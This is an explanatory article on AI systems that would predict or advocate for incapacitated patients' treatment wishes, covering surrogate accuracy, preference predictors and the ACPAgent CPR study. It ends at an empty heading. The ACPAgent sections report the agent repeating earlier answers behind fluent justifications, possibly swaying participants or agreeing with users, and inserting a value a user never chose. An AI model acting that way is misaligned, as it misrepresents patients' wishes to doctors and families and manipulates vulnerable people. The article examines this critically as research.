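# AI systems that represent a person's values in end-of-life and other high-stakes decisions

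## Deciding for someone who can no longer decide

In surrogate decision-making, other people make medical choices for a patient who has lost the ability to make them. Relatives usually do this with doctors, based on what the patient wrote or said earlier. Researchers now propose that an AI agent (software, usually built on a large language model, that acts or speaks on someone's behalf) could help them or take over part of the work. Most proposals and experiments concern end-of-life care.

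A patient has weeks to live and is only partly conscious. If her heart stops, the hospital team will by default attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), using chest compressions and often electric shocks and assisted breathing to restart it. Her relatives disagree about whether the team should try, and nobody is sure what she wanted. In *Words to Describe What I’m Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) used this scenario in workshops in Singapore, where 15 people practised training a prototype agent, ACPAgent, to make such choices for them.

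In these cases, the patient lacks decisional capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Capacity depends on the decision, so someone may be able to say which visitors she wants but be unable to weigh the risks of resuscitation. According to Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lack capacity when a key medical decision must be made. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Stacey Kusterbeck that by some estimates someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions.

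If the patient had done advance care planning (ACP), she would have discussed and recorded, while she still had capacity, how she wanted doctors to treat her later. People usually record this in an advance directive, which states their treatment wishes, names someone to decide for them, or does both. The person she names is her health care proxy. If she named nobody, most US states direct doctors to a ranked list of relatives. A surrogate is anyone who decides for her, whether she named them or they came from the list. How binding these documents are depends on the country. Sim and colleagues explain that doctors in Singapore who are deciding on resuscitation need not follow either an advance care plan or a legally appointed proxy, though they must consider the patient's best interests.

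Surrogates use two standards to decide for a patient. Under substituted judgment, they choose what the patient would have chosen, and under best interests, they choose what would be best for her, with her wishes as one consideration. Funer and Hempeler set out the accepted order of priority. Surrogates should first follow any relevant wishes the patient expressed while she had capacity. If she expressed none, they should work out her likely choice from her values, past decisions and statements on related subjects. They should turn to best interests only if she never had capacity or if nobody knows anything about her preferences or values.

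In the CPR case, the relatives may be arguing about different things. One might believe that she would have refused, and another that a little more time would be good for her. Under the accepted order, the first claim takes precedence if anyone can establish it, but surrogates often don't think in that order. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on their preferences.

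### Why a directive often fails to settle the matter

A written directive can sometimes resolve disagreement about a patient's care, but most people never write one, as Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) note in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* Wendler estimated for Kusterbeck that only about 20% of people have designated a surrogate. The directives that do exist are often too vague for the decision at hand or address a different decision. For example, a refusal of "heroic measures" does not settle whether a doctor should give antibiotics for pneumonia.

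According to Sim and colleagues, clinicians often cannot open a form that the patient completed at another institution, which makes regular review impractical. Many people don't know that they can update their documents, and some update them only when they face an acute threat such as COVID-19. The intended continuing conversation is reduced to a single form filled in years earlier, and the patient's wishes may have changed since then.

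Even when a patient has expressed a clear wish, their care orders may not match it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multicentre study in which recorded care orders agreed with patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. And people who know what a directive says do not necessarily think a surrogate should follow it. CU Anschutz's *How do surrogates make treatment decisions for patients with dementia* describes a national survey experiment about hospitalized older adults by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and her co-authors. Respondents leaned towards comfort care when the hypothetical patient had dementia and towards life-extending treatment when the patient did not, even if the directive asked for the opposite. They did not face the pressure of a real ward, so the result reflects what people think is proper, but it is still worrying for anyone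 relying on a directive.

### How often surrogates get it wrong

With no usable directive, the decision depends on how well the surrogate knows the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time, a figure that recurs throughout this literature. The review pooled 16 studies with 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs, 151 hypothetical scenarios and 19,526 paired answers.

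In these studies, researchers asked patients whether they would want a given treatment in a described situation, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reprints one scenario, in which the patient imagines having had a major stroke and spent months in a coma on a breathing machine, with little prospect of waking. The patient then says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Surrogates' accuracy, the share of pairs in which the two answers matched, was 68%. Surrogates whom patients had picked were no more accurate than next of kin, and pairs who had already discussed treatment did no better than those who hadn't.

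That last finding is less certain than it sounds. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, covers scenarios of cognitive impairment and reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. Two of the older studies in it suggest that discussion helps. In Sulmasy's 1994 study of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and in Matheis-Kraft's 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after they had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher. However, *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that discussion only makes surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know, without making them more accurate.

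Researchers cannot test a surrogate's accuracy when it matters most, because a patient without capacity cannot say what she wants now. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that real accuracy is lower than 68%, since surrogates at a bedside have to absorb medical facts while stressed and grieving. Measured accuracy also depends a good deal on the choice of scenarios. Surrogates scored 78% in a subset that dealt mostly with familiar matters such as coma and CPR.

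Raw agreement has a further weakness, and it bears on every later comparison between surrogates and machines. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs about a clot-dissolving drug, with no treatment as the alternative. Surrogates predicted correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everybody would have scored 97.5%. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

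$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each group says yes. With $p_o = 0.96$ and $p_e = 0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 0.951$, kappa is about 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all four stroke scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5%, but kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. These surrogates knew what most people want but showed very little knowledge of what their own relative wanted when that relative was unusual.

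Indifference is probably not the main reason surrogates' choices differ from patients' wishes. The partners in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should respect each other's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some of the mismatch may also come from differences in how much risk each partner accepts. Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008), in *Substituted Judgment*, argue that the evidence leaves the substituted judgment standard without a sound moral basis. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) more cautiously concluded that predictive ability cannot justify reliance on surrogates, but left open whether families and patients benefit from it in other ways.

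### What deciding does to the surrogate

A 2011 review by Wendler and Annette Rid found that deciding for a patient harmed at least a third of surrogates, most often through stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. The review covered 11 quantitative and 29 qualitative studies of 2,854 surrogates, most of whom researchers had questioned months or years after the decision, as HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* reported. Nine of the 40 studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped. Knowing which treatment fitted the patient's preferences was the factor that most commonly eased the burden, according to Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*.

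In *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, Andersen, Butler and colleagues (2023) later used answers from 748 surrogates of critically ill patients in five intensive care units in Pittsburgh. After six months, the surrogates rated their regret about life-support decisions from 0 to 100. No regret was reported by 27%, mild regret by 54% and moderate to strong regret by 19%. Scores were about 10 points higher if the patient had died or was severely dependent by then. In a second model that excluded patient outcomes, limiting life support before death was associated with scores about 6 points higher.

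Having an advance directive was not significantly associated with regret in either of the main models. This fits poorly with Wendler and Rid's finding about known preferences, but having a form on file is different from knowing someone's wishes, and the models explained only a few percent of the variation in regret. Regret is also a poor test of whether a surrogate chose well, because a son can do exactly what his mother asked and still regret it after watching her die.

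### Why "correct" means faithful to this person

The decision about CPR near the end of life is difficult in two separate ways: it is high-risk and high-subjectivity. Sim and colleagues call a decision high-risk when it can bring large financial or emotional losses and is hard to reverse, and they include cases where ambiguity can lead people into catastrophic error. They call it high-subjectivity when it requires interpretation in context and several outcomes may be equally valid. Reading a scan for a tumour is high-risk but low-subjectivity, because whether a tumour is present is a matter of fact. Choosing a paint colour is low-risk but high-subjectivity.

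A doctor can estimate whether CPR would restart the patient's heart and what condition she would be in afterwards, but medical expertise can't settle whether that condition would be worth living in. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a survey in which most seriously ill patients said they would decline treatment if they would survive with severe functional or cognitive impairment. In the Singapore workshop's scenario with the divided family, 12 of the 15 participants refused CPR and three chose it, and neither choice was a mistake. A rule that refused CPR for everyone would misrepresent those three.

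One participant, remembering her husband's death, wanted CPR in most of the situations even though she knew that it seldom works, so that her children would know that someone had tried. A surrogate who considered only her comfort, or only her odds of survival, would have misjudged what she wanted. So a "correct" decision here has to reflect the particular person's values, including the weight she gives to other people.

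### Agent autonomy and human control

Designers of any AI system used in this situation have to decide how much it should do by itself and how much say humans should keep. For decades engineers treated these as a single question. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, and each step up reduces human control.

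In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) split the ladder into two scales, one for automation and one for human control, so a design can score high or low on each. A camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer still decides what to shoot and when. Sim and colleagues replaced automation with agent autonomy (how far an AI agent acts without human approval) and used the two scales to sort the roles their participants imagined for an agent in care planning.

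| Agent autonomy | Human control | Everyday example from Shneiderman | Role in care planning from Sim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mousetrap | Educational tool with which people rehearse possible situations |
| Low | High | Bicycle | Elicitor that helps people clarify their values before humans decide |
| High | Low | Airbag | Legal proxy that upholds the person's wishes and can dictate the decision |
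| High | High | Camera | Proxy that argues for the person's wishes, with human sign-off |

Automation and human control can both be dangerous in excess. Shneiderman's example of too much automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the user manual did not describe and pilots were not trained to override. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have prevented. Human control can also go wrong in care planning. One workshop participant recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the opposite.

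His story also shows a difference between using a camera and making decisions about a patient's care. The photographer who controls the camera is the person it serves. Once a patient has lost capacity, "human control" means control by someone else, such as a relative or a doctor, and a design can score high on that scale even when the patient's own wishes have no effect on the decision. Neither scale measures patient autonomy, a person's right to govern their own life.

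Researchers disagree about what an AI system should do when a patient can no longer decide and her relatives cannot agree. Some want it to predict what she would have chosen, either from the preferences of similar people, as a patient preference predictor does, or from data about her. Others want an AI advocate that presents and defends her stated wishes but leaves the decision to humans. A more radical proposal would give the AI legal authority to decide, especially for people who have no surrogate. Still others would use AI earlier, to help people choose and record what they want while they still can, so that humans can speak for them later.

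## Predicting what the person would choose

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a question of fact, what the patient would have chosen, with a moral claim, that others should choose the same. Anyone who accepts the moral claim has reason to want the most accurate answer to the factual question, whether it comes from a person or a computer. In hypothetical tests, relatives predict the patient's choice correctly about two-thirds of the time, so a more accurate method would give more patients the treatment they wanted. Supporters of prediction need to show only that a computer would make fewer mistakes than the people who now have to guess, even if it doesn't know the patient well.

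They also expect a prediction to help the family. In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) note that surrogates who feel sure of a patient's wishes sometimes say they reported a decision rather than made one. One of them, explaining why she had no regrets, said, "I was carrying out her wishes." A prediction might give some of that relief to relatives who are unsure, and it might shorten their arguments with each other and with doctors. Rid and Wendler would use a prediction only when both the patient's wishes and the medically best treatment are unclear, so a clear directive would still come first. Patients with no family or friends to consult have the most to gain.

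### From a survey to a probability

Shalowitz and colleagues tested the idea in 2007 with a crude rule. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule ignored everything about the individual patient, yet it matched surrogates' accuracy on the same scenarios. Rid and Wendler expected facts about the patient to make the predictions more accurate, so they designed a patient preference predictor (PPP) that would use them.

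The first step would be to survey a representative sample of adults in a region such as the United States, asking each person 110 to 130 questions. Most questions would cover the respondent's age, gender, education, religion and its importance to them, health, mood, attitudes to death, and contact with people who lack capacity. Six would concern general goals, such as whether to prolong life even if its quality falls. The rest would present 10 to 20 scenarios in which the respondent has lost capacity, and ask whether they would want treatment and how strongly.

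Each scenario specifies how impaired the patient already is, how burdensome and risky the treatment is, what condition it may leave her in, how likely each outcome is, and how long that outcome would last. In one example, an unconscious patient could have very burdensome treatment, with a good chance of returning to good health, a low chance of 6–12 months in poor condition, and a slight chance of dying. Without treatment, she would receive palliative care and die. Rid and Wendler describe treatments this way because burden and outcome strongly influence what people choose. It is hard to say whether you would want gallbladder surgery if you had Alzheimer's disease when nobody tells you what would happen afterwards.

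Statisticians would then work out how respondents' characteristics relate to their answers. Rid and Wendler leave the choice of method open, but logistic regression is a simple candidate:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

Here $p$ is the probability that someone wants the treatment in a given scenario, each $x$ is a characteristic, and each $\beta$ measures how much that characteristic shifts the odds. A clinician would enter the patient's characteristics, match her situation to the scenario categories, and read off $p$.

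An invented case shows the arithmetic. Ruth is 74, a committed churchgoer who once cared for a sister disabled by a stroke. Ruth has now had a severe stroke herself, cannot communicate, and has pneumonia. Several weeks on a ventilator would give her some chance of living for a year or more in a nursing home, able to recognise her family but not to manage her own affairs. Without the ventilator, she will die within days. She left no directive. Her son is sure she would want the ventilator, and her daughter is sure she wouldn't.

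Suppose that 35% of respondents who are under 70, not religious and have never cared for an incapacitated relative want treatment in this scenario. Suppose also that being over 70 multiplies the odds by 0.8, strong religious belief by 1.6, and experience of caring for such a relative by 0.6. For Ruth, that gives:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.35}{0.65} \times 0.8 \times 1.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.41, \qquad p \approx 0.29$$

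The family would learn that Ruth has a 29% chance of wanting the ventilator. If the model is well calibrated, doctors who withheld ventilation from everyone with her profile would be wrong about 29 people in every 100, and the family could not tell from the prediction whether Ruth is one of them.

A PPP would also depend on the quality of its data. Clinicians would get much of their information about Ruth from her children, and Rid and Wendler warn that relatives may project their own religious attitudes onto a patient. The survey could miss people who refuse to think about incapacity, because they may refuse to answer questions about it. These people are also the least likely to leave any record of their wishes.

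### From her own words to a prediction

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed predicting a patient's choice mainly from material about that patient. Their personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would be a large language model adapted to one person, a "digital psychological twin" that surrogates and doctors could question about treatment.

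The material used to build a P4 could include emails, blog posts, social media activity, health records and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and ideally it would be medically relevant. A person who still had capacity might also fill in a questionnaire about hypothetical treatments, or play a phone game that made her choose repeatedly between, say, a longer life and a more independent one. If she had already lost capacity, relatives could answer questions about her. Developers could also start from a model trained on population surveys, which would in effect build a PPP into the P4.

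Critics object most to using social media data, because people post a curated version of themselves. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that people also polish their answers in advance care planning, for example by stressing family and religion over personal freedom. That is a fair point, but it casts doubt on both sources and doesn't make the posts more trustworthy. Planning conversations at least address the treatments in question, such as ventilators.

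A language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. There are two main ways to adapt one to a patient. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller body of the patient's own text, so that the model's output moves towards her opinions and ways of arguing. They can give one source more weight by repeating it, for example by training ten times on Ruth's medical questionnaire and only once on her shopping history. In prompting, developers leave the model unchanged. They give it the patient's material and a description of the decision, and ask what she would choose. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, whose work Earp and colleagues cite, used prompting to simulate 1,052 people from two-hour interviews.

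A fine-tuned model may fall back on opinions common in its original training data, which is the mistake a P4 is supposed to avoid. With either method, the answer may change when someone rewords the question. Earp and colleagues regard these as engineering problems. Developers can adjust how strongly the new text affects the model, and they can ask the question in several wordings and combine the answers. But as of April 2026, the team had not completed or formally tested its own detailed prototype. It did cite another group's P4-like system that performed about as well as typical surrogates.

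Earp and colleagues want a P4 to predict both which treatment a patient would choose and how she would want others to decide for her, including how much to involve her family. They also want it to estimate how certain and strong her preferences are. They hope surrogates could see which of her statements or actions a prediction is based on.

In Ruth's invented case, suppose her children let the hospital use her emails and clinic records. The P4's report might predict with moderate confidence that she would accept the ventilator. It would show them an email in which Ruth wrote that her sister's life in the nursing home was worth living as long as she still knew the old hymns, and a doctor's note that Ruth dreaded "being kept going by machines". This prediction is the opposite of the PPP's, because caring for her sister led Ruth to a different view from most people with that experience. Her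 daughter, who had never seen the email, might ask whether Ruth would have accepted for herself what she accepted for her sister. The children would also have to decide whether Ruth's fear of machines applied to a few weeks on a ventilator.

They can check the email themselves but cannot easily check the stated confidence. Language models sound confident whether or not the evidence supports them, so Earp and colleagues want developers to find a way for a P4 to calculate and display its uncertainty. The list of passages also calls for some caution, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for an answer it reached in another way.

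### Group statistics as evidence about one person

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the PPP's method with a problem in law. Suppose one company owns 99% of the blue buses in a town, and a blue bus kills a man. Many legal scholars think a court should not hold the company liable on that figure alone, although civil cases normally require only a probability above 50%. The figure reflects how many blue buses the company owns, not how its drivers behaved. Sharadin argues that people form and revise their preferences for reasons, so it can seem disrespectful to treat Ruth's preference as if her age and religion had settled it.

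Defenders of the PPP reply that a characteristic can predict a choice without causing it. If people born in the American Midwest refuse aggressive treatment more often, a patient's birthplace is useful evidence even if it didn't influence her. They also distinguish hospitals from courtrooms. A court presumes that the company is not liable and needs good evidence to overturn that presumption. Doctors would mostly use a PPP where neither option is presumed, so they have no reason to exclude any evidence.

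The reply about presumptions doesn't cover every decision. CPR is the default, so a prediction that a patient would refuse it would have to overcome a presumption, and the bus comparison is still persuasive in that case. It is least persuasive for a patient with no relatives and no known wishes, because her doctors would have only group statistics to guide them.

A P4 largely avoids Sharadin's objection by using Ruth's own words, but it still makes an inference from them. Rzepiński and colleagues want certainty that the decision will match the patient's preferences. In a 2026 reply to their critics, Earp and colleagues argue that no surrogate could meet that standard, and perhaps not even the patient herself.

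A more practical worry is that errors would affect some groups more than others. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, identifies two groups for whom AI prediction may work poorly: people whose preferences are unusual for their age or gender, and people who are rare in the training data, for example because of migration. A PPP used across a whole health system would tend to fail the same kinds of people each time. Surrogates are not clearly better, since those in the stroke study from the previous section also showed little knowledge of their relatives' wishes when those wishes were unusual.

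### Predicting a choice without sharing the reasons

Some critics think that even an accurate prediction can fail to respect a patient. Earp and colleagues attribute a strong version of this view to the philosopher Stephen John, who holds that decisions for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she would have used herself. The PPP calculation used both Ruth's faith and her age, but she might regard her faith as a reason to accept treatment and her age as irrelevant.

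Defenders answer that the calculation uses Ruth's age as evidence of what she would choose, not as a reason for choosing it. Earp and colleagues add that nobody applies John's standard to relatives. If a son correctly reports what his mother said last week but never learned why she said it, doctors don't accuse him of disrespect.

Defenders of the PPP also offer a thought experiment in which you win a million dollars on a game show if your spouse correctly guesses all your treatment preferences. You would want your spouse to use whatever method gave the right answers, including statistics you would never have considered yourself. The example shows that people can value accuracy for its own sake, but the prize makes accuracy the only thing that matters. A dying woman might also want her family to understand her, and a correct guess from a computer would not give her that.

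Other critics doubt that a language model can understand a patient's reasoning, but Earp and colleagues think it may not need to. It helps a family to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if they never find out why. A P4 could also find his reasons, perhaps in an old email, so that people can assess them.

But a concession in the same paper makes the patient's reasons relevant again. The philosopher Ben Schwan had asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her deeper values, and Earp and colleagues prefer the second. If a patient would have refused intravenous drugs only because of a morbid fear of needles, they say, doctors should not withhold the drugs for that reason now. This is sensible, but someone then has to separate the patient's fears from her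 values, which requires asking why she wanted what she wanted. It also complicates testing, because researchers usually score predictions against the choices people state, and fear may have shaped those choices.

Funer and Hempeler object that a prediction is not an act of will. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that a person who writes an advance directive is making a choice, as well as providing evidence of what she would choose. No inference from Ruth's emails can make that choice for her, however accurate it is. According to Funer and Hempeler, the P4's supporters accept that deliberately expressed wishes should come first, so the dispute is mostly about patients who left none. Whether prediction supports these patients' autonomy depends on what autonomy means, as the German survey notes. If it means making one's own decisions, neither a prediction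 nor a surrogate can restore it. If it means being treated in line with one's own values, a more accurate prediction helps.

### People who would not want a prediction

In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) argues that people may care about how others work out what they want. Ruth might want the right treatment but hate the idea of a hospital inferring it from her demographic profile or her private emails. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse a P4 altogether, or exclude particular sources, such as posts more than ten years old that no longer reflect their views. Someone who disliked the use of her emails could answer a questionnaire instead.

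Most people seem open to the idea. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey by Wendler and colleagues in which 78.9% of 1,169 respondents supported using a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% opposed it. Respondents were judging a PPP, though, and in 2024 Earp and colleagues said there was no evidence yet about how patients would feel about a P4. Someone who is happy for a model to use her age may not want it to process thirty years of her letters.

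Asking people in advance for consent to use their data does not help with those who never answer, and a predictor is mainly meant for patients who left no instructions. In 2024 Earp and colleagues listed several options for these patients, including getting a relative's consent and using only public material, but did not choose between them. By 2026 they wanted explicit consent from the patient or a proxy for each type of data, at least at first. A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could in principle predict whether a patient would have objected to its use, but it might have to process the patient's private messages to do so.

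Defenders of the PPP accept that wishes about the process matter, but usually give them less weight. Suppose that using a patient's birthplace, against her wishes, raised the chance of a correct prediction from 55% to 75%. Defenders argue that her autonomy favours using it, because the treatment happens to her while her surrogate's reasoning does not. They would still count her wish as a reason against using it, and a strong enough wish could prevail. This takes a narrow view of what belongs to a person's life, since a woman who never let anyone read her letters might well consider her privacy part of her life.

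### Advice to the surrogate

According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler's *Use of a patient preference predictor to help make medical decisions* (2014) considered three roles for a prediction. Surrogates and clinicians could use it to aid discussion. It could also be a "weak default", which doctors follow unless a surrogate objects, or a "strong default", which they follow unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values. In Wendler's survey, 54% of respondents wanted their family simply to receive the prediction. Another 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and only 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected.

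The P4's proponents want it to have the most modest of these roles, at least at first: supporting the decisions of surrogates and clinicians, who would remain responsible for them. Relatives with legal authority would decide whether and how to use it. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the proponents, told Kusterbeck that the AI "need not be followed blindly", but that surrogates and doctors could give its predictions some weight. Other critics share the aim but reject the design. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* proposes a different AI system for the same job.

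For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 supported the idea of a patient preference predictor (PPP). But they thought that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a PPP because they decided according to the patient's best interests. This is a problem for the whole argument for PPPs, because better predictions of what a patient would have chosen are of little use to surrogates who decide on a different basis.

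A prediction could put pressure on a family even if it is only advice. If the P4 predicts that Ruth would accept the ventilator, her daughter may feel that she has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that families could choose not to see the prediction. They add that explaining her disagreement might help the daughter notice whether she is speaking for her mother or for herself, but concede that it might only add to her distress. Rid and Wendler similarly warned in 2014 that a stated probability of error could unsettle relatives who had felt sure. They proposed a controlled trial to test whether predictions help or harm surrogates, and whether it matters if doctors offer the predictions as information or treat them as a default.

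## Speaking up for wishes the person has stated

If a patient has already told people what she wants, someone needs to find what she said and repeat it to the doctor, even if her relatives are panicking or disagree with her. Some researchers would give this job, which requires no prediction of her wishes, to an AI advocate that she had trained while she still had decision-making capacity.

In Singapore, people can appoint a Nominated Healthcare Spokesperson to represent their wishes and make their preferred medical decision if they can't speak for themselves, according to NHG Health's *What is Advance Care Planning?*. An AI advocate would also represent the person's wishes, but would leave the decision to others. It would matter most to people with nobody to appoint, and 6 of the 15 participants in the ACPAgent study could not name a trusted proxy. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients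 who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, whose team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built ACPAgent, says that for a growing number of people the alternative to AI is "nothing, or a stranger who has never met them".

There is good reason to try AI advocates, but one that misreports a patient's wishes could do more harm than having no advocate, because a doctor might trust it more than her own guess. The ACPAgent study gives some idea of how well an agent can learn to speak for someone, though its headline result overstates the agent's performance.

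### How participants trained ACPAgent

Sim and colleagues ran four workshops with 15 adults aged 40 and over, recruited for their first-hand experience of life-limiting illness. Six had such an illness themselves, and 13 had seen it in close family or friends. Everyone watched a two-minute video about advance care planning and read an information sheet about CPR. According to the sheet, fewer than 17% of hospital patients survive CPR and go home, and it succeeds in fewer than 5% of people with end-stage chronic illness.

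Each participant then gave the agent three sets of preferences. They picked the daily activities that mattered to them, such as spending time with loved ones, and their goals of care, such as avoiding suffering or prolonging life. They also rated, on two scales from 1 to 10, how they would trade a longer life against pain and against cost.

Participants then completed five rounds, each with a new scenario that asked whether they would want CPR if their heart stopped. They recorded their own choice and reasons before pressing a button to see the agent's recommendation, so it could not have affected that choice. The agent explained its thinking, gave a decision that began "I think you would choose", listed its reasons, and ended with a plain yes or no. Participants then reported whether they agreed and what the agent had missed. They could change their preferences before the next round, and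 nine did so at least once.

The participants practised training an agent, but no machine learning took place. The agent was GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that much stronger models have since overtaken. The software put each participant's latest answers into the next prompt, because fine-tuning the model would have been too slow for a live workshop.

The software passed on only the most recent round, as the researchers told participants. By the fourth scenario, the agent had no record of what someone had chosen in the first two or why. Yet according to its prompt, GPT-4o had long-term memory and should learn cumulatively across rounds. The prototype could not keep a person's commitments for twenty minutes, though a real advocate might have to keep them for twenty years.

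### What the 86.7% figure measures

Participants reported agreeing with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). They judged the agent after reading its reasons, which could have changed their minds, so this rate is not directly comparable to the 68% accuracy of human surrogates.

A fairer test compares the agent's recommendation with the choice the participant had already recorded. Sim and colleagues list all 75 pairs, of which 56 (74.7%) match. In the other nine cases of agreement, participants said the recommendation fitted their own decision, although they had already chosen the opposite option.

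| Scenario | Participants who chose CPR | Times the agent recommended CPR | Matching pairs (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treatable infection | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 2. Incurable cancer, 1–2 years left, still fairly well | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 3. Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4. Long dependency, nursing home, worries about cost | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 5. Weeks to live, reduced consciousness, family divided | 3 | 6 | 12 |

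Even 74.7% overstates how well the agent could predict a person's choices. From the second round on, the prompt included the participant's previous choice, and the agent recommended that same choice in 57 of those 60 cases. A program that only repeated each person's last answer would have matched 43 of the 60 new choices. GPT-4o, given all the preferences, reasons and feedback, matched 44. Guessing the most popular answer to each scenario would also have come close.

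Participants changed their answer 17 times from one scenario to the next, but the agent's recommendation changed with them only twice. The table shows this delay in the number of people choosing CPR, which fell from six in scenario 4 to three in scenario 5, while the agent's recommendations for it rose from three to six. One participant noticed the problem when the agent suggested CPR after she had refused it. She said her confidence in the agent would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it.

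So the agent did well for people who gave the same answer throughout and badly for people whose answer depended on the situation. This is a serious weakness, because an agent that can't tell situations apart is hardly better than a form with a single box to tick. But it may be weak evidence of what a better system could do. Repeating someone's last answer is sensible when there is little else to go on, and a newer model with a full record of the person's choices might do much better.

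The woman who wanted CPR so that her children would know someone had tried chose it in four of the five scenarios and refused it only in scenario 2. The agent recommended CPR in scenario 2 and recommended against it in scenario 3, the opposite of what she wanted in both cases. Her reasons were also hard to fit into the preference menus. An agent might easily take one of the listed goals, "Avoiding being a burden", as a reason to refuse CPR, but the burden she worried about was her children's guilt if nobody tried. Asia Research News lists family guilt among the factors that the model handled poorly, along with affordability and the real odds of recovery.

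### Did the agent help people reflect, or did it sway them?

The most interesting results in the study are the nine times a participant accepted the opposite of their own choice. One 51-year-old man made the same choice as the agent in only two scenarios but reported agreeing with it in four, so he must have accepted its choice over his own twice. Yet he also told the group that decisions about life support were too painful for a bot to make.

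Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's reasoning helped people examine their own thinking. This is plausible, since many people don't know what they want until they talk it through, and a good conversation with a nurse changes minds too. The agent also drew on the participants' own preferences. In at least six of the nine cases, it recommended what the participant had chosen in the previous scenario.

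But that last fact also suggests a less favourable explanation. If the agent mostly repeated the previous answer and added a fluent justification, people may have replaced their choice for the new scenario with one they had made for a different scenario. GPT-4o could presumably have argued the other side just as fluently. Participants could not question its reasoning, since the agent gave one reply per round. Sim and colleagues accept that calling the agent personalised may have made people trust it more.

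Choo told Asia Research News that he would "caution against reading 86.7 percent as a success metric". High agreement could mean that the agent had captured people's values, but it could also come from participants being polite or deferring to machines, or from a model that tends to agree with its users.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations fairly easily. They could give some participants a well-argued recommendation for whichever option they had just rejected, regardless of their preferences, and count how many changed their minds. They could also ask everyone again a week later, without the agent. The Singapore team did neither. Until someone does, it seems safer to assume that at least some of the nine changes were due to the agent's influence. Wrongly assuming influence would lead designers to add some unnecessary checks, while wrongly ruling it out could lead a doctor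 to mistake the model's opinion for the patient's wish.

Choo worries about more than the yes-or-no answer. A system that supplies the words for someone's values also shapes them, so she may adopt a phrase that came from the model, and a position with it. Asia Research News calls this "authorship blur". Sim and colleagues print an example of their prompt at work that shows how easily this could happen. The invented user chose spending time with loved ones, avoiding pain and not being a burden, but GPT-4o's reply also lists "preserving independence", which she never selected, as one of her key values. A real user might well agree, since most people value independence, and it would then count as something she had said.

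When a participant refused CPR and then agreed with a recommendation for it, the next prompt contained both responses. Someone has to decide which one the advocate should present as her wish. The obvious solution is to ask her again while she can still answer, but the prototype had no step for this.

### The agent that agreed with everyone

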